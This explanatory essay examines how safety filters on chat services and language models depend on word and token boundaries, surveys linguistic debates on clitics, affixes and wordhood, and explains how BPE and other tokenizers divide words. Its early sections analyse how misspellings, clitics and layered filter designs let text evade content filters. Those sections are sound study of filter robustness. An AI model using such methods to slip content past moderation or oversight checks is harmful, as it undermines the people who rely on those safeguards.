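# Clitics, subword tokens and the evasion of safety filters

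## What the question asks

A safety filter is a program that reads text and decides whether to block it or flag it for review. Chat services run filters on their members' messages, and companies that offer language models (the systems behind AI chatbots) run them on both users' messages and the models' replies. Many filters depend on where one unit of text stops and the next begins. The units may be words or shorter chunks that a computer has picked out statistically, but their boundaries don't reliably match those of the pieces of language that carry meaning. Linguists have a similar problem. They have no simple definition of "word", partly because of elements such as the English possessive "'s", which cannot stand alone but does not behave like an ordinary ending. Filters may have the same difficulty, and people could exploit it to evade them.

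Suppose a baking forum bans the word "muffin". Members can write it plain ("I ate a muffin"), inflected ("I ate two muffins"), with a clitic attached ("the muffin's wrapper") or misspelled ("I ate a mufin"). Anyone who knows English understands all four, but whether a program flags them all depends on the units it works with.

A *morpheme* is the smallest piece of language that carries meaning or a grammatical function. *Linguistic Inspired Graph Analysis* (2021) uses the standard example, "cats", which consists of "cat" and the plural "-s". "Muffins" likewise consists of "muffin" and "-s". The "'s" of "muffin's" is a kind of morpheme called a clitic, which the textbook chapter *Kinds of morphemes and morphological processes* describes as depending on another word, its host.

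An *orthographic word* is a stretch of writing between spaces or punctuation marks. "I ate two muffins" has four of them. "Muffin's" is one or two, depending on whether the apostrophe counts as a punctuation mark, which programmers settle by convention. A program that searches for the orthographic word "muffin" finds it in "muffin's" only if the apostrophe does count.

A *token* is one of the units a language model processes: a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. One tokenizer might leave "muffins" whole while another splits it into "muff" and "ins", which doesn't match the word's morphemes, "muffin" and "s". *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) compares several tokenizers on a single Arabic word that means "and they will recognize it". The tokenizer for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, split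 the word into eleven tokens, the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 into three, and one designed to follow morpheme boundaries into five.

The *reader* is the person or model that receives the text once the *filter* has checked it. On the baking forum, the reader is another member. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, lists filters that work on both a language model's inputs and its outputs. The reader is the model for an input filter and the user for an output filter.

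### Three kinds of filter

A *listed-word filter* checks text against a list of words or strings, using a rule for what counts as a match. The chat service Discord describes four such rules in its developer documentation, *Auto Moderation*: the keyword must be a whole word with whitespace around it, begin a word, end a word, or appear anywhere. Asterisks mark the looser rules. In Discord's examples, "bake\*" catches "baked" and "\*press\*" catches "espresso". Context does not affect the result. For example, one list that *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits removes any text containing one of its sexual terms, whatever the text is about.

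A *subword classifier* is a trained filter that reads tokens and outputs a score. People first follow a written policy to label many examples as acceptable or not, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the two groups. The developer then picks a threshold, and the classifier flags text that scores above it. The classifier does not receive the policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that it has to infer the policy from what the flagged examples have in common. Because its score depends on the tokens in a passage and the patterns it learned from such tokens in training, it can flag a passage that contains no forbidden word or pass one that does.

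The remaining kind is a *language model asked to judge the text*. It reads the text along with a policy written in ordinary prose, and its verdict depends on how it interprets both. The forum's moderators could write "no discussion of muffins, under any name or spelling" and change the rule the next day without training anything. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025. Its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the judge needs more time and computing power. In a test that counted an answer as right only if the model applied several policies correctly at once, the larger model scored 46.3%. This kind of judge also reads tokens, so it is not exempt from the problem.

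The line between a classifier and a judge is not sharp. *CoPE* (2025) describes Google's ShieldGemma and Ai2's WildGuard as language models fine-tuned to sort text into safe and unsafe under fixed categories. They count as classifiers here because changing their policy requires more training.

Developers also combine different kinds of filter. The guard for the Polish language models in *PLLuM* (2025) has three trained classifiers and a keyword engine. When a classifier flags text, the guard can prompt the language model to revise its answer or refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used two filters to remove text about biological threats from a model's training data. The first was a list of 6,178 terms. Documents with two or more of these terms went to the second, a classifier trained on 198,184 documents. The rest, about 92% of the main training data, stayed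 in without further review.

How the layers connect matters a good deal for evasion. If each layer examines everything and any one can block, a writer has to get past them all. If a layer that uses little compute selects what a more compute-intensive layer examines, getting past the first is enough. When the first layer is a word list, for example, the second never examines text that the list misses, however good the second layer is. *Deep Ignorance* uses this second arrangement, as does a system that OpenAI reports using for biology and self-harm, in which small classifiers select the content that a reasoning model reviews.

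### What it means to be keyed to a boundary

A filter is *keyed to* a boundary if moving that boundary, and changing nothing else, can change whether the filter catches the text. For example, Discord's guide for moderators says that the keyword "Test Filter" catches "test filter" but not "testfilter", although the two differ only by a space.

The looser rules depend on fewer boundaries, but they still depend on some. The pattern "\*muffin\*" catches the word whether or not spaces surround it, so joining the word to its neighbour doesn't evade the filter. A space in the middle, as in "muf fin", still breaks the match unless the program strips spaces first.

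Token boundaries are harder to reason about because they do not appear in the written text. To find out whether a classifier depends on them, an experimenter can feed it the same string divided in two ways, "muffins" whole and then "muff" plus "ins", and compare the verdicts. An ordinary writer can't do this, because common tokenizers divide a given string the same way every time. The writer can move the boundaries only by changing characters, and can't directly control where the new ones fall. Alqahtani and colleagues point out that even small typos can change the division. "Mufin" may therefore differ from "muffin" in both its letters and its token boundaries, and if a classifier passes it, either difference could be the reason. Evidence that misspellings get past classifiers does not show, without further tests, that token boundaries are the cause.

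A filter can also be keyed to a boundary without being weak. The definition requires only that the verdict *can* change, and a score can change a lot without crossing the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set their threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. A shift in token boundaries that cut a passage's score from 0.90 to 0.10 would still have left it flagged.

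### Evasion, misses and false alarms

Let s be the original text and s′ the changed one. Write M(s) for the meaning the reader recovers from s, and F(s) for the filter's verdict. A deliberate change from s to s′ is an *evasion* when

M(s) = M(s′), F(s) = flag, and F(s′) = pass.

This is a narrow version of a standard idea, the evasion attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it as an attack that produces samples whose classification the attacker can change, often with very small alterations. In its example from image recognition, people can still recognise the altered picture. Altered text must also keep the original meaning. The taxonomy traces demonstrations of such attacks on spam filters to 2004.

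A change doesn't count as evasion if the filter would have passed the original, since there was nothing to evade. Nor does it count if the reader is left guessing, since the writer has only garbled the message. Because M belongs to a particular reader, the same change can count for one reader and not for another. For example, a spelling that forum members decode at a glance might give a language model nothing it can use. Evasion is possible when the reader can work out more than the filter can. That difference is large when the filter is a word list, which can work out almost nothing. It should be smaller when the filter is a language model about as capable as the reader, but only tests can show how much smaller.

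A *miss* is a text that the filter should flag but passes, and that nobody has altered to evade it. For example, the list contains only "muffin" under the whole-word rule, so when somebody who has never heard of the ban writes "two muffins", the post goes up. Another member, who knows about the ban, adds the "s" on purpose. The filter's input and output are the same in both cases, but the writer's intention differs. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar line by excluding failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy" from their taxonomy.

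The distinction matters because there is no reason to expect the two to occur at the same rate. A miss rate is an average over whatever people happen to write, whereas an evader needs to find only one variant that works. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the documents it should have caught, which is impressive for such a simple device. But the test documents came from scientific papers, rewritten versions of them and web pages. Nobody had written them to avoid the list, so we can infer little from the figure about what a determined writer could do.

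Safety filters miss many sentences for reasons unrelated to the form of words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* ran three guardrail models (language models tuned to rate text as safe or unsafe) on 257,210 sentences that none of its training-data filters had flagged. Each guardrail rated between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. Much of the disputed material concerned politics, privacy or intellectual property, which the filters did not cover, so better handling of words or morphemes would not help there.

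A *false alarm* is the opposite error: the filter flags a text it should pass. Discord warns that a ban on "cat" can punish someone for writing "catch". On the baking forum, "\*muffin\*" would block "ragamuffin". The list in *Deep Ignorance* reached its 98% at the expense of many false alarms. Only 58% of the documents it flagged in one test set, and 44% in another, should have been flagged. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a list built to find stories and essays about AI turning against people. The aim was to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than a tenth of the training data. The terms that most often triggered the list were ordinary technical ones such as "neural networks".

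Designers can easily make a filter harder to evade by accepting more false alarms, and nobody can evade one that flags everything. Any comparison of how well two designs resist evasion therefore has to hold false alarms roughly constant, or at least report them.

Identifying misses and false alarms also requires an agreed standard of what the filter should flag, and there is little such agreement. In the same audit, the guardrail Llama-Guard agreed only loosely with the other two, with kappa values of 0.34 and 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Evasion is easier to define because the definition compares the filter's verdict on s with its own verdict on s′. Under this definition, a member whose innocent "ragamuffin" keeps getting blocked, and who respells it to get it through, has also evaded the filter.

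### Two separate questions

*Does a mismatch between a filter's units and the morphemes of the language make evasion easier?* Answering yes requires more than showing that the mismatch exists and that evasion happens. The filter must also depend on the boundary in question, the writer must be able to move that boundary and still be understood, and an otherwise identical filter whose units matched morphemes better must be harder to evade.

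*Would a filter that recognised morphemes prevent evasion?* A morpheme-aware filter breaks words into morphemes or reduces them to base forms before deciding what to flag. It would reduce both "muffins" and "muffin's" to "muffin" and flag them. Unlike the "anywhere" rule, it would leave "ragamuffin" alone. But an analyser that works from a dictionary could not match "mufin", because no English morpheme has that spelling.

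The two questions can have different answers. Mismatched boundaries might well help evaders, and morpheme analysis might still fail to stop them because their changes also damage the morphemes. Or the mismatch might hardly matter for a classifier trained on every form of "muffin", while a morpheme-aware list could still be useful on a forum whose moderators forgot to add the plural.

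## Why clitics and affixes defeat a simple definition of "word"

A moderator who bans the word "muffin" may need to decide whether "muffin's" contains it. The answer depends on what the "'s" is. If it is an ending, like the "-s" of "muffins", then "muffin's" is a single word, one of the forms of "muffin". If it is a small word that English spelling joins to the word before it, then "muffin's" is two words, and one of them is "muffin". Linguists disagree about cases like this, and many have concluded that the problem is the notion of a word itself.

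A *root* names an object, an action or a property, as "muffin", "eat" and "warm" do. A *bound* morpheme, such as "-ed" or "'s", cannot form an utterance by itself. An *affix* is a bound morpheme that attaches only to roots of one class, as the past tense "-ed" attaches only to verbs. A *clitic* is a bound morpheme that is neither a root nor an affix, and it can stand next to words of different classes. These definitions are fairly recent and not everyone accepts them. Linguists have more often used a list of symptoms to tell clitics from affixes.

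### Six tests for clitics and affixes

The best-known list comes from a 1983 paper by the linguists Arnold Zwicky and Geoffrey Pullum. They started from cases that they regarded as clear, according to *Zwicky and Pullum 1983*, a summary from the University of California, Santa Cruz. Their clitics were shortened auxiliary verbs, such as "'ve" for "have" and "'s" for "is" or "has". (The possessive "'s" is a different morpheme with the same spelling.) Their affixes were the plural "-s", the past tense "-ed" and the superlative "-est". The two groups differ in six ways:

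- A. Affixes attach to one class of word and clitics to many. "-ed" attaches only to verbs, but the "'s" that stands for "is" attaches to whatever word ends the subject, even a preposition: "the man I spoke to's late".
- B. Affixes leave arbitrary gaps. Many speakers have no past participle for "stride", though nothing about its sound rules one out. "'ve" has no such gaps.
- C. Affixed words can have irregular forms, such as "oxen" and "best". "'ve" shortens "have" in the same way everywhere.
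- D. Affixed words can have unpredictable meanings. "Last" is a superlative of "late" but means "final", while "I've" means just what "I have" means.
- E. Rules that reorder a sentence move an affix along with its word, but they don't move a clitic along with its host. "Did" keeps its past tense at the front of "Did you want a cookie?", whereas "You could've been there" has no matching question "Could've you been there?"
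- F. A clitic can attach to a word that already carries a clitic, as in "I'd've". An affix cannot.

Zwicky and Pullum worded A to D as tendencies but derived E and F from a theory of grammar. *Guided reading*, a textbook's walkthrough of their paper, explains the theory. In this theory, speakers first build words, including their affixes, then arrange the words into sentences, and then attach clitics. The rule for forming questions applies after affixes are in place but before clitics are attached. Many linguists have since abandoned this order. Distributed Morphology, a model from the early 1990s, uses one set of rules to build both words and sentences. Linguists who prefer it can still observe that "could've" does not move, but they need another explanation of why this should separate clitics from affixes.

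All six tests group "n't" with the affixes, although it looks like a clitic such as "'ve". It has an apostrophe and is short for a full word ("not"), and Zwicky himself had earlier classed it as a clitic. It attaches only to a short list of auxiliary verbs, such as "have", "do" and "could" (A). Some combinations are rare or missing, since few people say "mayn't" and only some dialects have "amn't" (B). It produces irregular forms: "will" becomes "won't", "shall" loses its "l" in "shan't", and "do" changes its vowel in "don't" (C). It moves with its verb, so "You haven't been there" becomes "Haven't you been there?" (E). Nobody says "I'd'ven't", although "I'd've" is fine (F).

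The evidence on meaning (D) is subtler. "You can not go home", with stress on "not", can mean either that you are free to stay away, where "not" applies to "go home", or that you have no permission to go, where it applies to "can". "You can't go home" has only the second meaning. If "n't" were just a quick way of pronouncing "not", "can't" should have both. The negation in "you mustn't go home" applies to "go home" instead of "must", so the sentence means that you have to stay away, never that going is optional.

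*Cliticization vs. Inflection*, which restates the paper's data as formal definitions and theorems, scores "'ve" as affix-like on none of the six tests and "n't" on all six. The zero for "'ve" was expected, because Zwicky and Pullum chose it as a clear example of a clitic. The score for "n't" is evidence that it is an affix, and would be persuasive even without the two tests that depend on a theory. An apostrophe is therefore a poor guide to grammar. On this analysis, "could've" is a word with a clitic and "haven't" is an inflected form of a verb, though they look alike on the page.

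The possessive "'s" is harder to classify. It attaches to a noun in "my friend's house", but to an adverb in "the lady I met yesterday's offer", an example from *Types of clitics in the world's languages* (Haspelmath 2023). The offer is the lady's, but English spelling joins the "'s" to "yesterday", with which it has no direct connection in meaning. By test A this "'s" is a clitic. But other endings can interfere with it, which is typical of affixes. In both "anyone who likes children's ideas" and "anyone who likes kids' ideas", the ideas belong to the person who does the liking. The "'s" appears after "children" but disappears after "kids", apparently because "kids" already ends in the plural "-s".

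*Clitics*, an encyclopedia article by Marušič (2025), presents the English possessive as a clitic but adds that not everyone agrees. The possessive's history may explain some of the disagreement. Lowe (2015) traces it from an unambiguous affix in Old English to a clitic "in at least some contexts" today. Zwicky and Pullum's list of six tests has no rule for a split result, so when the tests disagree, the answer depends on which of them matter most.

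### Ten criteria for a word

The same difficulty arises with words in general. Linguists divide grammar into morphology, the structure of words, and syntax, the combination of words into sentences, so both depend on a way to identify words. Haspelmath (2011), in *The indeterminacy of word segmentation and the nature of morphology and syntax*, examined the ten most important criteria for doing so and argued that none of them is adequate, alone or combined with others.

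Five of the criteria concern the form as a whole: whether speakers can pause at its edges, whether it can occur alone, whether it can move around the sentence while its parts stay in order, whether other material can interrupt it, and whether it combines with many classes of neighbour. The other five concern its parts: whether "and" can join them, whether a pronoun can refer to one of them, whether one of them can move to the front of the sentence, whether they change shape unpredictably, and whether they match meanings one to one. In Haspelmath's view, a successful definition has to pick out roughly the units that people write between spaces, because a unit that looked nothing like those would not deserve the name "word".

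Word boundaries don't always match the places where speakers can pause, although one popular idea defines them that way. People can pause between words, even if they normally don't, but nobody can pause between "muffin" and "'s", and linguists generally count clitics such as "'s" as words. Speakers of Dalabon, a language of northern Australia, also pause in the middle of what linguists analyse as single long words. A speaker dictating one such word, which means "he will get firewood", paused before the part for "wood" and again before the part for "get".

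The idea that a word is whatever can occur alone goes back to Leonard Bloomfield, who in 1933 defined a word as a minimal free form. A free form can be a complete utterance, such as "Here" in answer to "Where are you?", and a minimal one does not consist entirely of smaller free forms. This definition excludes "firewater", because "fire" and "water" can each occur alone. But it counts "a flower" as one word, because "a" cannot occur alone. "Put it away" would be one word for the same reason.

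The definition also makes "take the money" a word, because many English verbs, such as "take", need an object. Few linguists would accept that, even if they agreed that "a-" is a prefix in English, as similar elements are in other languages. The criterion does work in one direction, because a form that can occur alone is not an affix. The apparent exception is "ish", as in "Was it exciting? Ish", but most linguists say that "ish" has become a word in this use.

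A more promising test is whether something can interrupt a sequence, but it has counterexamples in both directions. "He loved" counts as two words because "never" can come between them. The test risks circularity because it seems to require that the interrupting material be a word, but Haspelmath avoids this by requiring only a free form, which "never" is. However, nothing can come between "both" and "my" in "both my parents", so the test would count them as one word, though nobody writes "bothmy". In Pawnee, a language of North America, a single word can be interrupted. The verb *tātukut* means "I have cut it for you", but in "I have cut your arrow" the word for "arrow" goes inside the verb, giving *tāturīkskut*.

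English speakers also interrupt words for emphasis, as in "abso-bloody-lutely", where a free form sits inside "absolutely". Applied strictly, the criterion would make "absolutely" two words, "abso" and "lutely", although neither means anything and the break does not fall between the morphemes "absolute" and "-ly". One response is to treat "absolutely" as one unit of grammar but two units of pronunciation. That requires a second kind of word, based on sound, and the two kinds often have different boundaries. Different sound-based tests can also give different boundaries. In Turkish, the stretch of speech within which vowels must match differs from the stretch over which speakers assign stress.

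Zwicky and Pullum's test A is based on non-selectivity. In Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus, the past tense "-na" attaches only to verbs, while "-ni", which means "too" or "and", attaches to nouns, adjectives, verbs and whole clauses. Lezgian spelling joins both to the preceding word, but many linguists would call "-na" an affix and "-ni" a clitic, and so a kind of word.

Other non-selective elements can't be words, however, because they are only tones. In Òko, a language of Nigeria, speakers express "in" by putting a high tone on the first syllable of a phrase. The tone falls on "mirror" in the phrase for "in the mirror", but in the phrase for "in God's house" it falls on "God", which comes first, although the location is the house. The tone attaches to the edge of the phrase, much as the English possessive does. Some linguists therefore treat both the tone and the possessive as inflections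 that attach to phrases. If they are right, non-selectivity does not prove that an element is a word, and the status of Lezgian "-ni" is uncertain again.

The remaining criteria also have exceptions. "And" can join parts of words, as in "pro- and anti-war". In "McCarthyites are now puzzled by him", "him" refers to McCarthy, whose name appears only as part of a word. Unpredictable changes of shape, supposedly a sign of affixes, also occur in Russian prepositions, which Russians write as separate words. The preposition meaning "with" is *s* before most words that begin with "mn-", but *so* before the word for "me".

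Linguists usually combine several criteria, which might succeed together where each fails alone. Haspelmath compared nine studies that did this, including Zwicky and Pullum's, and found that no criterion appeared in all nine. Non-selectivity and the "and" test were the most common, with six studies each, and no study used pauses. Authors who can choose their tests can choose ones that agree. These studies still teach us a good deal about particular languages, as the analysis of "n't" shows, but they don't provide a general method because they use different tests.

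Whether Spanish "te" ("you") counts as a word or an affix depends on which of its properties is put first. "I want to kiss you" can be *quiero besarte* or *te quiero besar*. In the second version, the pronoun stands next to the verb for "want", although it belongs with the verb for "kiss". That mobility suggests a separate word. But "te" always stands next to some verb, which suggests an affix. French also suggests an affix, because "Pierre sees and hears them" has to be *Pierre les voit et les écoute*, with "them" repeated before each verb like a prefix. Marušič follows the common practice of calling such pronouns clitics, while Haspelmath calls them affixes. They can agree on every fact about Spanish and French and still disagree, because they put different properties first.

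Another response is to treat wordhood as a matter of degree, with clear words at one end, clear affixes at the other and clitics somewhere between. Haspelmath objects that this is informative only if linguistic elements cluster around those types. If they are spread evenly, calling some elements typical words and others borderline cases only restates what linguists expected to find. In 2011 there was no systematic evidence of such clusters, though he acknowledges that better data might reveal them.

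### Spaces as a convention

English readers' sense of where words begin and end may largely be knowledge of where to put spaces. Western scribes wrote without spaces until about a thousand years ago, and Chinese, Japanese and Sanskrit writing does not mark words with them. Spacing rules can also be inconsistent. Germans write the infinitive marker *zu* separately in *zu gehen* ("to go") but inside the word in *wegzugehen* ("to go away"). Spanish spelling separates *te* from the verb when it comes before and joins it to the verb when it comes after. Missionaries and linguists who devised spellings for Bantu languages disagreed about whether to join certain elements to the following verb, so some of these languages appear to have long words and others short ones.

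The spelling of the Basque article hides its grammar. "The house" is *etxea*, from *etxe* ("house") and the article *-a*, which looks like a suffix on the noun. But "the new house" is *etxe berria*, with the article on *berri* ("new"). Haspelmath counts the article as a clitic because it attaches to whichever word comes last, noun or adjective. English "the" does much the same job but is written as a separate word, while Hebrew writers join the clitic for "to" to the word after it.

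Haspelmath reports an experiment in which John Peterson asked six speakers of Kharia, a language of India, to divide twelve sentences into words. They could read and write Hindi but not Kharia, so they had no spelling rules for it to fall back on. They disagreed on the word count of every sentence. For one sentence the counts ranged from one to four, and for another from seven to ten. The result counts against the idea that anyone who speaks a language can tell where its words end. But the sample was tiny, and the speakers had already learned word spacing from Hindi, so we can conclude little from it about people who have never learned to write.

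It is somewhat awkward to test every criterion against written spaces and then argue that written spaces are partly arbitrary. A defender of words could reply that where a criterion and the spelling disagree, the spelling may be wrong. Haspelmath's partial answer is that each criterion, applied strictly, produces units that hardly anyone would accept as words, such as "take the money". The defender would need a criterion that linguists were willing to follow even when it contradicted their spelling habits, and so far nobody has found one.

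### Definitions by stipulation

By 2023 Haspelmath was proposing definitions that have sharp boundaries but are not meant to describe natural units. He defines a clitic as a bound morpheme that is neither an affix nor a root. Since an affix attaches only to roots of one class, only non-selectivity separates clitics from affixes. The rest of Zwicky and Pullum's tests are no longer part of the definition, so researchers can investigate, for example, whether clitics have fewer irregular forms than affixes do, without the definition determining the answer.

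Many linguists prefer to define clitics by sound. Marušič defines them as stressless elements that depend on a neighbouring word for their pronunciation. Haspelmath objects that affixes usually depend on their neighbours in the same way, that not all languages have word stress, and that some clitics carry stress, such as English "too" in "she liked it, too". Marušič also mentions exceptions, including a Slovenian pronoun that is stressed at the end of a short answer. A stress-based definition may still suit a particular language, but it is hard to apply to all languages.

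The definition of a word builds on that of a clitic. Grammaticon's *word*, an entry in an online collection of grammatical terms, gives it in three clauses. A form is a word if it is

1. a single morpheme that can occur alone, such as "ouch" or "now";
2. a clitic; or
3. a root or a compound, together with any affixes that it requires and possibly others.

The condition about required affixes covers roots like Latin *lup-* ("wolf"), which never appear without an ending, so *lupus* is a word but *lup-* is not. English "muffin" needs no ending, so it is a word by itself.

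By this definition, "the muffin's wrapper" has four words, although it has only two spaces. "The" is a clitic, since it can't occur alone and can stand before adjectives as well as nouns. "Muffin" is a root with no required affix. The possessive "'s" is a clitic, and "wrapper" is a root with the affix "-er". "Muffins" is one word, because the plural is an affix. The answer to the moderator's question is therefore that "muffin's" contains the word "muffin", and "muffins" is a different form of it. The definition also makes Spanish "te" an affix and the Basque article a clitic, without the need to weigh tests against each other.

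Its answer for "n't" is less certain. If an auxiliary such as "have" counts as a verb root, "n't" attaches to roots of a single class and is an affix, as Zwicky and Pullum concluded. But auxiliaries don't name actions as "eat" does, and Haspelmath groups many of them with function words such as articles. He suggests analysing the Italian auxiliary *hanno* ("they have") as two clitics, *ha* and *nno*, though he admits that linguists don't traditionally describe it this way. By the same reasoning, "n't" would be a clitic.

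Haspelmath acknowledges that other results are arbitrary. "Dis-" occurs in an adjective ("dishonest"), a noun ("disorder") and a verb ("disavow"). If it has the same meaning in all three, it is a clitic and therefore a word, which he calls unintuitive. Treating "dis-" as several different English prefixes with the same spelling avoids this result, but it requires a way to decide when two morphemes that look the same are the same. The adverb "however" also counts as a clitic, because it does not occur alone and is neither a root nor an affix.

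The line between clitic and affix could also be drawn elsewhere. Haspelmath counts a morpheme as a clitic if it occurs with more than one class of word, so Standard Arabic prepositions qualify even though they stand only before nouns and demonstratives. The linguist Peter Arkadiev suggested instead that only a morpheme with no restrictions would be a clitic, and affixes could be somewhat flexible. Haspelmath accepts that this is a logical alternative, but he prefers his own line because it is easier to check that a morpheme always keeps to one class than to check that it has no restrictions.

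Grammaticon concludes that a word, defined this way, can hardly be a basic concept of grammar. A list of three unlike cases does not look like a description of one natural thing. The definition is useful as an agreement about how to use a term, like a legal definition of "vehicle", and someone with a different purpose could reasonably adopt another.

Many linguists had already settled for defining the word separately in each language. Haspelmath accepts that this can be done but points out that an English word and a Turkish word may then be quite different kinds of unit, and that different criteria would pick out different units within most languages. No simple definition has been found that works for every language, though there are workable definitions that cover only one language or have several clauses.

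## How tokenizers divide words, clitics and affixes

A tokenizer has to assign every character of a text to some token, including those in "n't", whose status linguists can leave undecided. Most tokenizers combine a few hand-written rules that cut text into chunks with a vocabulary of units that a program compiled by counting which characters occur together in a large sample. Neither the rules nor the vocabulary contains a dictionary or a grammar, so when a token boundary falls on a morpheme boundary, it does so because of spelling or frequency.

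In the examples below, a raised dot marks a boundary between tokens. "Muffins" cut into "muff" and "ins" is muff·ins.

### Byte-pair encoding

Virtually all current large language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026). BPE began in 1994 as a way to compress data, and machine translation researchers adapted it in 2016.

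Training starts with a list of the words in the sample and how often each occurs. The program splits every word into single characters. It then finds the most common adjacent pair, joins that pair into a new token wherever it appears, and adds the token to the vocabulary. It recounts the pairs and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance, such as 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 or about 200,000 for GPT-4o.

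Suppose the whole sample is "cats" 5 times, "hats" 4 times, and "cat" and "hat" once each. The pair a+t occurs in every word, so its count is 5 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 11. The pair t+s occurs 9 times, c+a 6 times and h+a 5 times. The program merges a+t first. In the new count, at+s occurs 9 times, c+at 6 times and h+at 5 times, so it merges at+s next.

| | cats (5) | hats (4) | cat (1) | hat (1) | Next merge |
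|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | c·a·t·s | h·a·t·s | c·a·t | h·a·t | a+t (11) |
| After 1 merge | c·at·s | h·at·s | c·at | h·at | at+s (9) |
| After 2 merges | c·ats | h·ats | c·at | h·at | c+ats (5) |
| After 3 merges | cats | h·ats | c·at | h·at | h+ats (4) |
| After 4 merges | cats | hats | c·at | h·at | c+at or h+at (1 each) |

After two merges, "cats" is c·ats and "cat" is c·at. They share the token "c", but neither has a token for the whole noun. The plural "-s" has no separate token because the program has merged it with the end of the noun. After four merges, the plurals are single tokens, while the singulars are still two tokens each.

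If "cat" had occurred 10 times instead of once, c+at would have had a count of 15 after the first merge, against 9 for at+s. The second merge would have made the token "cat", and the tokenizer would have split "cats" into cat·s, as a linguist would. Counting finds some morphemes because they recur, but a morpheme is no more likely to become a token than any other string that recurs as often.

To divide a new text, the tokenizer splits it into single characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. With the four merges in the table and a vocabulary that also includes each individual letter, "bats" becomes b·ats. "Hatstand" becomes hats·t·a·n·d, with a boundary inside "stand", because the at+s merge joins the "s" to "at" before any other merge can use it.

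A language model receives each token as a vocabulary number, not as letters, and uses that number to look up a list of values it learned in training. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, illustrate the consequence with the word "dogs". If the tokenizer splits it into dog·s, the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but has to combine it with a plural. If "dogs" is one token, its values have to cover both the animal and the plural, and its number does not link it to "dog".

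Most words in running text are common enough to stay whole. Schmidt and colleagues cite a finding that, after training, 75–90% of the chunks BPE works on are single tokens. But this varies by language. In a sample of translated sentences that Altıntaş and colleagues tested, GPT-4o's tokenizer split 20% of English words and 71% of Turkish ones. Turkish builds long words by adding many suffixes, so each form of a word is rarer.

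### WordPiece, Unigram and bytes

WordPiece, which Google's BERT uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging pairs. It chooses the pair whose merger most increases the probability that a simple statistical model assigns to the sample, which isn't always the most frequent pair (Gow-Smith, 2025, *Space-Aware Subword Tokenisation and Complex Word Processing in Language Models*).

Unigram works in the opposite direction, starting with every string that occurs more than once in the sample and repeatedly discarding those whose removal least worsens its statistical model. It divides a new text by searching for the most probable sequence of tokens, since it has no merges to replay.

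Byte-level tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters. Computers store a character as one to four bytes. OpenAI's GPT-2 introduced a byte-level form of BPE. Because there are only 256 possible bytes, its vocabulary can include them all and so cover any text, including scripts and emoji that never appeared in the sample. A token can also be just part of a letter. For example, the Turkish "ğ" takes two bytes, and the tokenizer of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, puts them in separate tokens.

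Google's ByT5 uses bytes as tokens, with no merges. Its tokens can't straddle a morpheme boundary in English because every letter is a separate token, and the tokens of "cat" are always the first three tokens of "cats". However, ByT5 produces longer sequences, averaging 4.4 tokens per English word in the same sample of sentences, compared with 1.24 for GPT-4o's tokenizer.

### A hand-written definition of "word"

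The toy sample above was already divided into words. In a real tokenizer, fixed rules divide the text before any merging, in a step called *pre-tokenization*. Merges cannot cross the boundaries these rules set. Most tokenizers therefore split "New York" into at least two tokens, however often the two words occur together.

GPT-2's rules are a single regular expression, a kind of pattern that programmers use to search text. The chip company Cerebras publishes code adapted from OpenAI's original, with this pattern:

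```
's|'t|'re|'ve|'m|'ll|'d| ?\p{L}+| ?\p{N}+| ?[^\s\p{L}\p{N}]+|\s+(?!\S)|\s+
```

The vertical bars mean "or". At each point in the text, the program tries the alternatives from left to right and takes the first that fits. The first seven are English endings. The next three match an optional space followed by the longest possible run of letters, digits or other symbols, respectively. The last two match leftover white space.

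The part that reads ` ?\p{L}+` defines a word as an unbroken run of letters, plus the space before it if there is one. Like Grammaticon's definition, this one is stipulated and precise, but it refers only to spelling. It is therefore subject to every spelling convention that makes written spaces a poor guide to grammar, including the two ways of writing Spanish *te*. Under this definition, all Chinese text up to the next punctuation mark is one word.

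GPT-2's rule handles Hindi worse, breaking words wherever a vowel sign occurs. Many Hindi vowels are written as signs attached to consonants, and Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, classes those signs as marks instead of letters. GPT-4o's pattern allows marks inside a word, according to a copy of OpenAI's code on Glama.

Because the space belongs to the word that follows it, "muffin" at the start of a message and "muffin" in the middle of a sentence are different chunks, and usually different tokens. Capital letters add more entries, since "the", "The" and "THE" are normally separate. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) counted these forms in cl100k, OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each. It has all six combinations of spacing and capitals for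 771 of them.

This treatment of spaces also makes prefixes harder to separate than suffixes. Gow-Smith gives examples from BERT's tokenizer, with an underscore for the space. "Joint" is the single token _joint, and "jointed" is _joint·ed, which matches its morphemes. But "disjointed" is _di·s·jo·int·ed. A root that follows a prefix has no space in front of it, so the tokenizer can't use the entry _joint and must build the root from entries without a space. Similarly, "true" is one token and "untrue" is _un·tr·ue.

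Even when a tokenizer divides related words correctly, they may not share a token for their root. BERT's tokenizer divides "beatable" into _beat·able and "unbeatable" into _un·beat·able. The suffix "able" has the same number in both words, but the root has different numbers because _beat and beat are separate entries. Newer tokenizers also divide words in the wrong place. Those of GPT-4 and Llama 3 both divide "unicycle" into _un·icycle, as though "un" were the negative prefix, and "unequal" into _une·qual.

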